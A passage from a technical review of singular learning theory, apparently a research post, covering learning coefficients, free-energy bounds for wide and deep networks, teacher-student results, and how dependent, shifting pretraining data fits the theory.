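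Ji and colleagues provide some evidence about real spectra from Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters. They computed the curvature of the loss on a bracket-matching task for one attention head or feedforward block at a time. In the quadratic formula, the product of the inverse temperature (the factor that multiplies the loss) and the prior variance takes the place of n. As this product rose from 10⁴ to 10⁶, the sum grew roughly as its 0.6 power, which corresponds to a ≈ 1.7. The sum never leveled off, because the spectrum had no gap between important and unimportant directions. If a whole model had the same value of a on ordinary text, the threshold at 20 tokens per parameter would be about 100 parameters, but this is a big extrapolation from separate components and a synthetic task.

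When the curvatures fall exponentially, sᵢ = e^(−ci), only about (log n)/c directions are above the resolution threshold. The slope λ(n) is then about (log n)/(2c), and the complexity term of the free energy is about (log n)²/(4c). Banerjee proves the general version of both cases, in which the number of directions above the threshold determines how fast the complexity term grows.

### A network that learns zero

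So far the models have been regular. Dmitry Vaintrob (2026), in *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it*, argues that limited resolution matters just as much in singular ones (SLT is singular learning theory). The example is a small network with one input, one output and 128 hidden units:

f(x) = a₁ tanh(b₁x) + … + a₁₂₈ tanh(b₁₂₈x)

The network has 256 parameters and no biases. The inputs follow a standard normal distribution, and the function to learn is zero. The network outputs zero if every output weight a is zero, if every input weight b is zero, or if the units cancel. When all the weights are zero, all the second derivatives of the loss are also zero, so the quadratic formula cannot count directions there.

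Vaintrob counts them in the space of functions instead. The Hermite polynomials, one of each degree, are uncorrelated with each other when the inputs are normally distributed. Writing f as a sum of them turns the loss into a sum of squared coefficients, one for each degree, which Vaintrob calls modes. Only odd degrees appear, because tanh is odd.

The coefficients shrink very fast, at a rate that depends on the distance, π/2, from the real line to the nearest pole of tanh. If the input weights are no larger than 1, the squared coefficient of degree k falls roughly as e^(−π√k). At degree 101 it is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, so detecting that mode would take around 50 trillion samples, more than the 33 trillion tokens in DeepSeek's largest run.

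With n samples, the visible modes are those with k below about (log n/π)², and half of these degrees are odd. Each visible mode can add at most about ½ to the slope. This gives a ceiling of

λ(n) ≲ (log n)²/(4π²)

and a corresponding ceiling of (log n)³/(12π²) on the complexity cost. Constant factors are missing from both. According to Vaintrob, a careful version of the ceiling on λ(n) is easy to prove. The further guess that λ(n) actually grows in proportion to (log n)² is heuristic, since it assumes that the modes can vary independently of each other.

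To check the guess, Vaintrob sampled parameter settings at a range of inverse temperatures and estimated λ(n) from the average loss. The estimates grew as the square of log n, as predicted. Vaintrob warns that sampling at low temperature is notoriously hard to get right and that the measurement may be flawed.

The post compared this growth with a limit of λ = 64. It argued that λ is at most 128/2 because setting all 128 output weights to zero gives the right function for any input weights, so the data need to fix only 128 directions. Vaintrob believed that the worse singularity at the origin did not lower λ further. By the mode count, λ(n) could not reach 64 before about 7 × 10²¹ samples. Vaintrob concluded that the limiting theory applies only when n is roughly exponential in the size of the model, and that at any realistic n something other than the singularity must explain most of the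 degeneracy.

### The correct coefficient

Ben Gerraty, in a comment, and Watanabe, by email, both pointed out that the true coefficient is much smaller than 64. Vaintrob agreed and attributed the figure of half the width to a faulty memory.

Miki Aoyagi and Watanabe had published the exact value in 2005. Watanabe (2026), in *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning in Wide Neural Networks*, restates it for a tanh network with one input, one output and H hidden units:

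λ = (H + i² + i)/(4i + 2)

where i is the integer part of √H. For H = 128, i is 11 and λ is 260/46, or about 5.65. For large H the value is close to √H/2.

The missing volume lies near the origin, where f is a series in odd powers of x and the coefficient of x^(2p−1) is proportional to Σ aₕbₕ^(2p−1). The prior probability that all the input weights shrink to about n^(−t) is about n^(−128t), which adds 128t log n to the free energy. But weights this small make the high powers of x too weak to detect, so the output weights no longer have to cancel them. Each power that remains detectable adds ½[1 − 2t(2p−1)] log n.

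The total is smallest at t = 1/46, where the eleven powers from x to x²¹ are visible and x²³ is exactly at the limit of resolution. This minimum divided by log n is 128/46 + 11/2 − 121/46, which is again 5.65.

*Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) expresses the same calculation as a budget problem. The budget is the number of spare input weights. Each power in the activation function's Taylor series uses an amount equal to its degree, and 2λ is the number of powers the budget covers, starting with the lowest and counting a partly covered power as a fraction. With a budget of 128 and degrees 1, 3, 5 and so on, the first eleven powers use 121. The remaining 7 covers 7/23 of the next, so 2λ ≈ 11.3.

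This rule shows how λ depends on the activation function. The same budget gives λ = 7.75 for e^x − 1, whose series contains every power, and 5.89 for swish, a smooth relative of ReLU whose series contains powers 1, 2, 4, 6 and so on. In general the rule gives only an upper bound, but it agrees with the known exact values for networks with one input.

Watanabe's paper compares a network that learns all its weights with one whose input weights stay frozen at random values. The number 64 is λ for the frozen network, which is a linear regression on 128 fixed functions and therefore regular. Training the 128 input weights as well reduces λ by a factor of 11. In a larger example, with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and 10,000 hidden units, λ is 500,000 for the frozen network and at most about 13,700 for the fully trained one, which has twice as many trainable parameters.

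Those coefficients describe the large-n limit, but Watanabe also proves an inequality that holds at every n. The frozen network's free energy, averaged over its random input weights, is at least as high as the trained network's. The proof applies Jensen's inequality once.

Vaintrob's argument works as intended for the frozen network, because the same mode count limits its λ(n) from above and the limit of λ(n) really is 64. For the trained network, the thresholds need recomputing, and they also depend on the inputs. In Watanabe's paper, the inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, so large inputs never occur and the high-degree parts of f are much weaker. If the input weights are again at most 1, the squared coefficients shrink by a factor of about 12 per degree, and only about (log n)/4.9 odd modes are visible.

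The table gives the n at which half the number of visible modes equals λ.

| Network | λ | n with normal inputs | n with inputs between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 units, input weights frozen | 64 | 7 × 10²¹ | 10²⁷⁴ |
| 128 units, all weights trained | 5.65 | 3 million | 10²⁴ |
| 1,000 units, all weights trained | 15.8 | 7 × 10¹⁰ | 10⁶⁸ |
| 10,000 units, all weights trained | 50 | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 10²¹⁴ |

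The omitted constants could easily change these rough figures by a factor of 100, which matters for the 3 million figure but hardly at all for the rest.

For Vaintrob's own example, the correction greatly weakens the argument. The mode count no longer rules out reaching the limit at a few million samples, although that is still about 12,000 samples per parameter. At large n, the experiment's estimates should eventually settle at 5.65 instead of climbing to 64. The conclusion still holds with bounded inputs or wider networks. At a trillion samples, λ(n) for the 128-unit network with inputs between −1 and 1 is at most about 2.8, half its limit.

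The true λ(n) probably approaches its limit more slowly than the mode count suggests. Units with similar input weights compute nearly the same function, so the network can't adjust its modes independently, and fewer of them count toward λ(n). The limit also depends on the input weights shrinking as n^(−1/46), which means that a thousand times more data shrinks them by only 14 percent.

### Does the limit recede as networks widen?

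Vaintrob accepted the new value of λ but replied that the fundamental issue remained, because the upper bound on the free energy still holds up to a very large n. For normal inputs, the mode count puts this threshold near n = e^(4.4 H^(1/4)), which grows more slowly with width than the original figure but still faster than any power of H. Increasingly wide tanh networks trained at a constant number of samples per parameter would therefore never reach the threshold.

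Gerraty was inclined to accept this, without having checked the mathematics, but observed that it relies on λ growing with the width. In some networks it doesn't. Aoyagi (2025), in *Singular learning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, gives exact coefficients for networks of linear layers, including the case where a softmax function turns the outputs into probabilities. Softmax ignores any constant added to all the outputs, which removes one output dimension. For two linear layers without biases followed by a softmax, the result is

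λ = ½ × inputs × (outputs − 1)

once the hidden width is at least the number of inputs plus outputs. Extra hidden units add parameters without changing λ. Gerraty concluded that the sample size needed to reach the limit should then not depend on the width either.

Gerraty's other counterexample uses ReLU units. Aoyagi divides the hidden units into groups that switch on for the same inputs, treats each group as a linear network, and adds up their coefficients. If the number of groups stays the same while each one gets larger, the sum stops growing.

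Kurumadani's rule helps explain the difference between linear and tanh networks. The series of a linear activation function has only one power, so the value the rule gives for λ soon stops rising as units are added, whereas tanh has infinitely many powers and the value keeps rising. Vaintrob agreed that λ is much lower for linear networks, and added that it is also low for activation functions whose series has large gaps between powers. If the only powers were 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, the rule would give at most 3.4 for 128 units.

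The linear counterexample does not contradict the original post, which already made exceptions for highly symmetric tasks on linear and shallow quadratic models and for models with around 20 parameters. Extra width also doesn't let a linear network compute anything new. ReLU is a better test, because a wider ReLU network can represent more functions. But it usually does so by adding groups, and Gerraty suggested only that the ReLU case would probably give a similar result.

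Even when λ doesn't depend on the width, a given sample may be too small for λ(n) to reach it. A linear network with softmax that reads 4,096 features and predicts one of 128,000 tokens has a λ of 262 million, however wide the hidden layer. Most of this comes from weights that tie individual tokens to individual features, and a token that appears ten times in the training text can't determine 4,096 weights. If token frequencies and feature variances fall off as power laws, λ(n) can stay far below 262 million for the same reason as in the regression. λ(n) still depends on the spectrum in Gerraty's examples, even though λ doesn't depend on the width.

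Vaintrob expects depth to make the comparison harder, because later layers can correct small errors made by earlier ones, so that settings far from any true singularity have almost no excess loss. At realistic n, such settings would be indistinguishable from singular minima and would contribute to λ(n) in the same way. Vaintrob therefore objects to calling the sampled estimates the learning coefficient, but still considers them a sound measure of complexity at the chosen n.

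## What has been proved for large networks

The free energy of a large network depends on how much prior volume lies near its best settings at the resolution of the data, and λ alone does not determine that volume. Several groups have studied the free energy without taking the fixed-model limit. Some prove upper bounds, while others calculate its value in a limit where the network and the sample grow together, mostly using non-rigorous methods from physics.

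### A bound for every sample size

Let L_min be the lowest loss that any setting reaches on the training sample, and let Vₙ(ε) be the prior probability of the settings whose training loss is within ε of it. For every n and every positive ε,

Fₙ ≤ n(L_min + ε) − log Vₙ(ε)

The bound follows from restricting the integral that defines Fₙ to settings with loss at most L_min + ε, which can only make the integral smaller. Each of these settings contributes at least e^(−n(L_min + ε)) times its prior weight, so the integral is at least e^(−n(L_min + ε)) Vₙ(ε). Taking minus the logarithm gives Fₙ ≤ n(L_min + ε) − log Vₙ(ε).

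The inequality does not require a fixed model, a smooth loss, independent samples or a true distribution that the model can represent, so it holds for a transformer trained on any text. The hard part is estimating Vₙ(ε). A lower estimate is enough, and it can be obtained by exhibiting a large set of good settings.

In a large model, the bound depends strongly on the choice of ε. Suppose Vₙ(ε) = cε^(d/2), as for a quadratic loss with a flat prior. The bound is then tightest at ε = d/(2n), where it exceeds the true free energy by about ½ log(πd). For Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, that ε is 0.025 nats and the bound is 13 nats too high. With ε = 1/n, it would be 815 billion nats too high, or 0.58 nats per token. So if d grows in proportion to n, the relevant volume for the free energy is the one at a fixed excess loss, whereas λ describes the volume as ε goes to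 zero.

The inequality cannot rank solutions. It also holds for any single region of parameter space, but if it gives 100 nats for one region and 110 for another, the second may still have the lower free energy. Ranking them requires a lower bound for at least one, such as

Fₙ ≥ nL_min − log(Vₙ(ε) + e^(−nε))

This holds because, after factoring out e^(−nL_min), the settings whose loss is within ε of L_min contribute at most Vₙ(ε) to the integral, and the rest together contribute at most e^(−nε). Using this bound requires showing that Vₙ(ε) is small, which means ruling out good settings that nobody has found. For a deep network, that is much harder than giving examples of good settings.

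### ReLU networks larger than the truth

Nagayasu and Watanabe (2023), in *Bayesian Free Energy of Deep ReLU Neural Network in Overparametrized Cases*, apply an averaged form of the inequality, with the expected excess loss K(w) in place of the training loss. In their setting, a ReLU network plus Gaussian noise generates the labels for independent inputs. The learner is another ReLU network, at least as deep as the true one and with enough units in every layer to contain it. If the inputs are bounded or never negative, then

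E[Fₙ] ≤ nS + (d*/2) log n + C

where S is the entropy of the labels given the inputs and d* is the number of parameters in the true network. The learner's own d does not appear in the logarithmic term.

The proof constructs a set of parameter settings that closely approximate the true network. The weights that reproduce that network must lie within about 1/√n of suitable values, which restricts them to a prior volume of about n^(−d*/2). Surplus units get negative incoming weights and biases. Their inputs come from ReLU units and are never negative, so the surplus units output exactly zero and their outgoing weights can take any value. Surplus layers get weights close to the identity matrix and positive biases, so they act linearly on the signal and the last layer can undo their effect.

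The first hidden layer is an exception because it receives the raw inputs. If these inputs are unbounded and can be negative, a surplus unit in this layer is active for some of them, so its outgoing weights have to be close to zero. The coefficient of log n then includes a term that grows with the number of surplus units in the layer.

The constant C depends on the learner. With nonnegative inputs and a prior symmetric around zero, forcing a weight to be negative halves the volume, which adds log 2, or 0.69 nats, to C. If nearly all the weights of a 70-billion-parameter learner feed surplus units, this part of C comes to about 49 billion nats. At 20 samples per parameter, that is 0.035 nats per sample, and it stays the same as the network and the sample grow at that ratio.

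The theorem also assumes that the learner can represent the truth. Nagayasu and Watanabe note that it is enough for some setting to come within o(1/n) of the true distribution, but at 1.4 trillion samples that means a gap far below 7 × 10⁻¹³ nats. A weaker version of the argument tolerates misfit. Suppose the learner contains a smaller network with d* parameters that misses the truth by b nats per sample. Confining the essential weights to within about 1/n of that network's values, instead of 1/√n, keeps the additional loss over the whole sample bounded, so

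E[Fₙ] ≤ n(S + b) + d* log n + C

One can then choose the smaller network that makes nb + d* log n lowest, and that choice grows with the sample.

*Free Energy of Bayesian Convolutional Neural Network with Skip Connection* (Nagayasu and Watanabe, 2023) proves a bound of the same kind for convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image. The bound's coefficient depends on whether the network has skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. With skip connections, the coefficient is again d*/2, because a surplus layer can output zero and leave the signal intact. Every extra convolutional layer adds to the coefficient if the network lacks them, since the layer has to pass the signal on itself.

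Nagayasu and Watanabe's experiment used a true network with one convolution and 26 parameters. The learners had one to three convolutions with four filters each, and the experiment sampled their posteriors by Langevin dynamics, a form of noisy gradient descent. If the asymptotic theory holds, n times the test error should be at most the bound on λ.

| Learner | Bound on λ | d/2 | n × test error (standard error) |
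|---|---|---|---|
| One convolution | 13 | 25 | 16.0 (1.9) |
| Two, no skip connections | 32 | 99 | 10.0 (0.9) |
| Three, no skip connections | 51 | 173 | 58.4 (2.3) |
| Two, with skip connections | 13 | 99 | 11.4 (2.3) |
| Three, with skip connections | 13 | 173 | 15.6 (1.2) |

Every error is well below d/2, and with skip connections the error hardly changes as layers are added. Three of the five exceed the bound, which could reflect the finite sample or a sampler that had not converged. Nagayasu and Watanabe attribute the unexpectedly low value of 10.0 to the sampler. The bounds of 32 and 51 are calculated with two filters in each extra layer, but the theorem's printed formula uses the learner's four filters and would give 87 and 161.

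The result is encouraging for transformers, which also have skip connections, but the proof does not cover attention. A head's attention weights always sum to one, so choosing the signs of its parameters is not enough to make its output vanish. The product of its value and output matrices must be nearly zero, and the volume of parameters that meet this condition shrinks as n grows.

Recent transformers use smooth activation functions such as GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. A GELU unit never outputs exactly zero over a whole range of inputs, so the construction fails in the limit of infinite data. At realistic sample sizes it works almost as well as before, because a unit whose input stays below −6 has an output smaller than 10⁻⁸ in magnitude, which is too small to detect with 1.4 trillion samples.

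### Trained and frozen features in wide networks

According to a well-known argument, very wide networks may avoid singular geometry altogether. If the weights stay close to their random starting values, an infinitely wide network behaves like linear regression on fixed features, which is a regular model. In the July 2026 paper on wide networks, Watanabe objects that the weights of practical networks do not stay close to their starting values, and that these networks perform better as a result.

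The main theorem compares frozen and trained input weights in a tanh network with M inputs, H hidden units and N outputs, where M and N are much smaller than H and H is much smaller than n. The true function is zero. Up to terms that vanish faster than 1/n, the expected errors are

- frozen input weights: HN/(2n)
- all weights trained: at most α(M) H^(M/(M+1)) N^(1/(M+1)) / n

where α(M) is a number between 0.7 and 1.7. There is no experiment, only the worked example with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and 10,000 hidden units, in which the bound on λ for the trained network is 13,737.

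The figure of 13,737 does not follow from the proof at that width. As in the network with one input, the proof shrinks the input weights to about n^(−t) to make the high-degree terms undetectable, which here adds a million times t log n to the free energy. But 100 inputs have 171,700 cubic terms, far more than the number of hidden units. As long as these terms remain detectable, the output weights can hardly vary.

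The solution t = 1/6, where the cubic terms disappear, gives the lowest bound on λ. Shrinking the input weights adds 166,667 and cancelling the linear terms adds 3,333, for a total of 170,000. The theorem's formula replaces the number of terms of each degree with a smooth approximation. With 100 inputs, it is accurate to within a factor of two only beyond roughly 10³⁵ hidden units.

The proof therefore supports a λ of at most 170,000 for this network, compared with 500,000 when the input weights are frozen. This means it supports a reduction in λ from training the input weights by a factor of at least 3, not 36. For a network with as many outputs as inputs and four times as many hidden units, like the feedforward block of many transformers, the same calculation shows that λ is at most a quarter of d/2.

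Watanabe splits the error of a general task into three parts: error from imperfect approximation, from estimating the weights the task needs, and from surplus weights. The theorem covers only the third, because a network that learns the zero function needs none of its units. Earlier work by Andrew Barron found the first part smaller for networks that learn their features. Watanabe treats the second as roughly equal for the two networks because it is difficult to compare.

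The theorem also takes n to infinity at a fixed width. In Watanabe's exact expression for the frozen network, the error depends on the eigenvalues of the matrix of average products between hidden units, and it approaches HN/(2n) only when n is large compared with the reciprocal of the smallest eigenvalue. The theorem does not specify how large n must be for the trained network.

Watanabe's inequality between the two free energies holds at every n. But the trained network's lower total free energy does not guarantee a smaller error on the next sample. That guarantee also requires that the gap between the two free energies not shrink as n grows.

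### More parameters than data

In *The Interpolating Information Criterion for Overparameterized Models*, Hodgkinson, van der Heide and colleagues (2023) consider models with more parameters than data points. They point out that statistical criteria for singular models still depend on the large-data limit. Their alternative removes the surplus parameters by a change of variables.

Suppose a model produces m outputs for each of n training inputs, or mn numbers in all, and has more than mn parameters. Hodgkinson and colleagues prove that its free energy equals that of a dual model whose parameters are those mn numbers. The dual prior for a given set of outputs integrates the original prior, divided by √det(JJᵀ), over every w that produces them, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to w. The equality is exact at finite n and d. The exact answer for the regression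 with d weights came from a similar step, replacing the weights with the distribution they imply for the labels.

The dual likelihood has an ordinary peak at the labels, so Laplace's method works again. Hodgkinson and colleagues first let the noise go to zero, which forces the model to fit every label exactly, and then let the prior concentrate. Neither n nor d goes to infinity. Of all the settings that fit perfectly, w* is the one the prior favors most. The resulting criterion penalizes w* for being improbable under the prior, for making the outputs sensitive to the weights, and for the curvature of the set of perfect fits around it. For linear regression with a Gaussian prior it becomes

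2 log |w*| + (1/n) log det(XXᵀ) − log n

where X is the matrix of inputs. In a test on random subsets of 1,000 handwritten digits, the criterion reproduced the second descent of the test error, which falls again once the number of features is well above the number of samples.

Pretraining violates most of the assumptions. The same context often has different continuations, so no model can reach zero loss on text. The derivation excludes the cross-entropy loss, and Hodgkinson and colleagues suggest substituting a squared error on the predicted probabilities. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, each prediction then counts as 128,000 outputs, and a 70-billion-parameter model could satisfy d > mn only if it were trained on fewer than about 550,000 tokens.

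### Width and data growing together

Statistical physicists have studied the joint limit directly. In their usual set-up, a "teacher" network with random weights labels random inputs, and a "student" network with the same architecture learns from the labels. The student is Bayesian and is given the correct prior and noise level, but not the teacher's hidden weights. *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* solved this problem for networks with one hidden layer, and *Statistical physics of deep learning* extended the solution to deeper ones (both Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025).

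In both papers, the number of hidden units H grows in proportion to the number of inputs M, and the number of samples n grows as M². The number of samples per parameter therefore stays constant, as it does in a compute-optimal series of language models. Barbier and colleagues give this similarity as a reason to study the limit.

The free energy per sample then tends to a constant, and no λ log n term appears. As in the regression, the complexity penalty grows in proportion to n. Finding the constant requires maximizing an explicit function of a few *overlaps*, which measure how closely the student's weights agree with the teacher's. One part of the function measures how well students with a given overlap predict the labels, and the rest measures how much prior volume those students occupy. The maximization balances these two parts much as the finite-n inequality balances ε against Vₙ(ε),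 but it gives the leading-order value instead of a bound.

The solution has two phases. With few samples per parameter, the student learns only the best quadratic approximation to the teacher. Above a critical value of this ratio, the student's hidden units begin to align with individual hidden units of the teacher, starting with those that affect the output most.

The calculation also shows which symmetries still matter when n and d grow together. The number of ways to reorder the hidden units is too small to affect the leading order of the free energy. With 4,096 inputs and 4,096 hidden units, its logarithm is about 0.002 nats per weight. Continuous symmetries can matter. If the activation is x² and the prior is Gaussian, rotating groups of hidden units into each other leaves the output unchanged. The number of independent rotations grows as M², as fast as the free energy, so the student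 can never identify the teacher's individual units. Almost any other activation removes this symmetry.

These results have not yet been proved. Barbier and colleagues use the replica method, a standard but unproven technique for averaging the logarithm of an integral, and assume that the outputs of networks drawn from the posterior are jointly Gaussian. In simulations with 150 inputs and 75 hidden units, the errors of sampled networks lay close to the predicted curves, although the sampler had started near the teacher. Ordinary training may not find the aligned solution. For some teachers, notably those with discrete output weights, the tested algorithms either failed to find it or appeared to need time exponential in M.

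Pérez Ortiz, Nwemadji and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization performance of narrow one-hidden layer networks in the teacher-student setting*, checked whether the order of limits matters here. They let the number of inputs go to infinity first and the width second, with the number of samples n proportional to the number of parameters. For activations without a quadratic component, such as tanh, they obtained the same optimal error as in the joint limit. For general activations, the two results agree at every ratio of samples to parameters only if the width becomes negligible compared with the number of inputs.

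Nguyen and Barbier (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, derive power-law learning curves from a teacher whose hidden units differ in importance. The output weight of unit i is proportional to i^(−β), with β above ½. The student can learn a unit only if n/M times its squared output weight, divided by the effective noise, exceeds a threshold that depends on the activation. If the student can learn k units, its squared error is of order

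kM/n + (sum of the squared output weights of the other units)

Each learned unit adds about M/n to the error because the student has to estimate its M weights, and each unlearned unit adds its whole signal. At first the number of learned units, k, grows as (n/M)^(1/(2β)) and the error falls as n^(1/(2β) − 1). Once n is well above H^(2β)M, the student has learned all H units and the error falls as 1/n.

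For squared error with a fixed noise level, the effective learning coefficient is proportional to n times the error, so it is of order kM, the number of weights that belong to learned units. It grows as n^(1/(2β)), the same rate as in the regression whose directions fade as i^(−a) with a = 2β, so a measured exponent alone can't show whether a network learned its features or only weighted fixed ones.

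Ignoring constants, the crossover to 1/n occurs at about H^(2β−1) samples per parameter. With β = 1 and H = 10,000 hidden units, that is 10,000 samples per parameter. At 20 samples per parameter, the student would have learned roughly 450 of the 10,000 units.

Nguyen and Barbier call their derivation heuristic. It removes one hidden unit at a time and assumes that the others act on it like Gaussian noise. They checked it by sampling. The sampler started with the learnable units already in place, so the simulations tested the predicted errors but not the predicted number of units. The network has independent Gaussian inputs, one real-valued output, and no attention. Extending any of these calculations to text would require a model of how text is structured.

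### Redundant weights and resolvable features

Watanabe concludes that singularities remain essential in wide networks. Katsevich and Katsevich remark that a constant ratio of n to d needs entirely different techniques, which counts against this conclusion, as does Vaintrob's argument about limited resolution. The disagreement is more about which quantity describes learning than about how networks learn.

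Watanabe argues that, as data accumulate, the posterior of a network that learns its features can jump abruptly from one singularity to another, while a network with frozen features has no such transitions. The joint-limit calculations show jumps of this kind and predict where they occur. The inequality between trained and frozen networks also supports Watanabe's argument.

The case against λ itself is stronger. A ReLU network that learns the zero function from nonnegative inputs has λ = 0, because all its units are switched off in a fixed share of the prior volume. With GELU, λ is positive. But 1.4 trillion samples would not be enough to distinguish a ReLU unit that is switched off from a GELU unit whose input stays below −6, so the two networks can have nearly the same free energy and different values of λ. When the number of samples n and the number of parameters d grow at a constant ratio,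 the relevant excess loss stays near a fixed value (0.025 nats in the Chinchilla-sized example), and the exact shape of the minimum has little effect at that scale. Volume still determines the free energy in this case, but calculating it requires a theory of the joint limit in n and d.

The existing theories also cover opposite cases. Watanabe's theorem assumes that every unit in the network is redundant, while the physicists' student has exactly the teacher's architecture. A language model is probably somewhere in between. Nguyen and Barbier's weak units come closest to this, because they are redundant until the sample is large enough to detect them.

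Their experiments also suggest that surplus units can hurt performance more with an ordinary optimizer than with a Bayesian learner. They used Adam, a common form of gradient descent, to train students to match a teacher with 100 hidden units. At two samples per weight, a student with fewer units did better than one with all 100, which overfitted the features it could not learn. But the students saw the same data 10,000 times, so the result may not hold for a single pass.

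## Whether training text counts as samples from one fixed distribution

Most of the results so far assume independent samples from a single distribution q, but pretraining text has dependent tokens and a changing mix of sources. The free-energy formula mostly still holds under these conditions if we redefine n and q. A bigger problem is that no language model reproduces the distribution of text exactly, and this mismatch can add terms that grow faster than λ log n.

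### Tokens, windows and documents

One way to handle dependence between tokens is to count whole documents as samples. Suppose N documents contain T tokens each, so that n = NT. A document's log loss is the sum of its tokens' losses. The loss per sample is then T times larger and the number of samples T times smaller, so nL stays the same. The posterior and the free energy also stay the same, because counting by document only regroups the factors of the likelihood.

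The excess loss K is also T times larger per document, but this doesn't affect λ or m, which describe the limit of small K. Only the logarithm changes:

λ log N = λ log n − λ log T

The remainder absorbs the difference, λ log T, which is constant for a fixed model.

That constant can be very large for a large model. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (SK Telecom, 2026) describes a model with 688 billion parameters. Its first training stage used 6.4 trillion tokens in windows of 4,096 tokens, where a window is the stretch of text the network processes at once. Counting windows instead of tokens lowers log n from 29.5 to 21.2. If λ were d/2, the term λ log n would fall by 2.9 trillion nats, or 0.45 nats per token, even though the free energy would not change.

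The amount of text in a token depends on the tokenizer. *Motif 3* (Motif Technologies, 2026) describes a tokenizer that can merge common word pairs such as "of the" into one token. The company estimates that its 12.5 trillion training tokens would be more than 15 trillion under other recent tokenizers.

Documents are often better to treat as samples than windows, because developers pack many short documents into one window. One of Motif's windows, about 262,000 tokens long, held 473 documents. The network could not use one document to predict another, so the window's loss was the sum of the documents' losses. Window lengths also change during training. SK Telecom increased its window length from 4,096 tokens to 32,000 and then 128,000, so windows from different stages cannot share one distribution.

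Regrouping does not remove all the effects of dependence. Suppose a model estimates the mean of numbers that have variance 1 and come in documents of 4,096. The model treats the numbers as independent, but any two in the same document have a correlation of 0.01. The variance of a document's total is then about 42 times what the model assumes.

*Equations of States in Statistical Learning for a Nonparametrizable and Regular Case* (Watanabe, 2009) covers regular models that, like this one, cannot represent the true distribution. The learning coefficient λ is still d/2, which is ½ here, and the posterior average still has an expected excess loss of λ/N per document. But the expected excess loss of a single best-fit parameter setting is tr(IJ⁻¹)/(2N), where J is the curvature of the expected loss and I is the covariance of the loss gradient. The two matrices are equal if the model is correct.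 Here I is 42 times J, so the best-fit setting's expected excess loss is 42 times λ/N.

A transformer can avoid much of this extra noise because it can infer from a document's earlier tokens what all its tokens have in common. If the model gave exactly the right probabilities for each token given the earlier ones, the loss gradients at different tokens would be uncorrelated, however strongly the tokens depended on each other.

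### Documents that depend on each other

Documents are not independent, but *Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics for Unknown Information Source* (Watanabe, 2022) assumes only that samples are *exchangeable*, meaning that their joint probability does not depend on their order. By a theorem of Bruno de Finetti, an infinite exchangeable sequence behaves as if someone first drew a distribution q at random and then drew every sample independently from q. For example, when a coin's bias is unknown, early heads make later heads more likely, but only because they are evidence about the bias.

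The free-energy formula then applies separately to each possible q. Watanabe (2024), in *Information Criterion WBIC and its improvement*, adds that as n grows, the theory's quantities converge to their values for the q that was drawn, not to averages over all possible q.

This accounts for whatever all the documents share, such as the period they come from, but not for tokens inside a document, whose order matters. Small clusters of related documents need different treatment. If every news event produces about ten articles and a larger corpus covers more events, the event is a better unit than the article, and the same rescaling applies. For general dependent data such as time series, Watanabe says methods for evaluating models and priors are not yet fully developed.

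### Mixtures that change during training

SK Telecom trained A.X K2 on four successive blocks of text:

| Stage | Tokens | Share of total | Window length |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 6.4 trillion | 78% | 4,096 |
| Advanced knowledge and reasoning | 1.4 trillion | 17% | 4,096 |
| Long context | 0.22 trillion | 3% | 32,000 |
| Longer context | 0.14 trillion | 2% | 128,000 |

The filters became stricter after the first stage. Distinct English web text made up about 58 percent of the tokens in the first stage and 16 percent in the second. Motif Technologies changed its mixture more gradually. After an initial phase with fixed proportions, it adjusted the proportions at every training step, and the number of datasets grew from 19 to 57.

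With a changing mixture, the formula refers to the average distribution, weighted by tokens:

q̄ = (n₁q₁ + n₂q₂ + …)/n

The expected loss over the whole run is n times the loss on q̄, so w₀ is the best setting for q̄ and λ describes the volume around it. The changes do not add sampling noise, and fixing the number of tokens from each source removes some randomness. The formula therefore keeps its form if every stage grows in proportion to n.

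However, the predicted excess loss of λ/n now applies to fresh text from q̄, which resembles neither the last stage nor the text that users will supply. A new stage can also change which solution the posterior favors. Suppose one solution is 0.0001 nats per token worse than another on A.X K2's first stage but 0.001 nats better on the second. Its total loss is 640 million nats higher than the other's after the first stage and 760 million nats lower after the second. The posterior would switch abruptly to this solution because of the new data, not because of a difference in λ.

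### The order of the data

The order of the data doesn't change the posterior, which depends on the data only through a product of likelihoods. Order does affect the result of gradient descent, and developers plan for that. SK Telecom used its most difficult and valuable text late in training, while lowering the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), a report on a Turkish language model, justifies a similar choice on the grounds that data shown at a low learning rate have a more lasting effect.

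Developers also repeat earlier kinds of text in later training to prevent forgetting. The later training mixture in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes 10 percent high-quality pretraining data for this purpose. In *ZGCM-1* (2026), on a model for mathematics and search, the corresponding share falls from 13 to 9 percent over three stages. A Bayesian learner would not need this repetition, because its posterior weights early and late samples equally.

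A running estimate of a mean shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the estimate w moves a fraction η of the way toward the batch average after each batch. With a flat prior, the posterior mean weights all batches equally, so A.X K2's first stage would contribute 78 percent of it. With η fixed at 0.001, the first stage's share of w falls below 10⁻¹¹ by the end of the roughly 26,000 updates in the later stages. Setting η to 1/t at update t gives exactly the equally weighted average, so the order no longer matters.

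Each gradient step with learning rate η reduces the influence of earlier data by a fraction ηs in a direction where the loss has curvature s. A network can therefore forget early data in sharp directions but retain it in flat ones, and no single average distribution describes what such a network has learned.

### Models that cannot reproduce the text

Even at its best parameter setting, a language model has a higher loss than the entropy of text. Because the model is also singular, this gap means that the relatively finite variance condition can fail. The condition may not be mild for text, although Levine calls it "a mild variance bound".

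Watanabe (2010), in *Asymptotic learning curve and renormalizable condition in statistical learning theory*, gives a condition that is easier to picture and implies relatively finite variance. A problem is *renormalizable* if, near the best settings,

L(w) − L(w₀) ≥ A · D(p₀‖p_w)

for some positive constant A. Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the best setting's distribution p₀ to that of w. In other words, a setting can make different predictions from the best one only if its expected loss is correspondingly higher. If the model contains the truth, the two sides are equal with A = 1.

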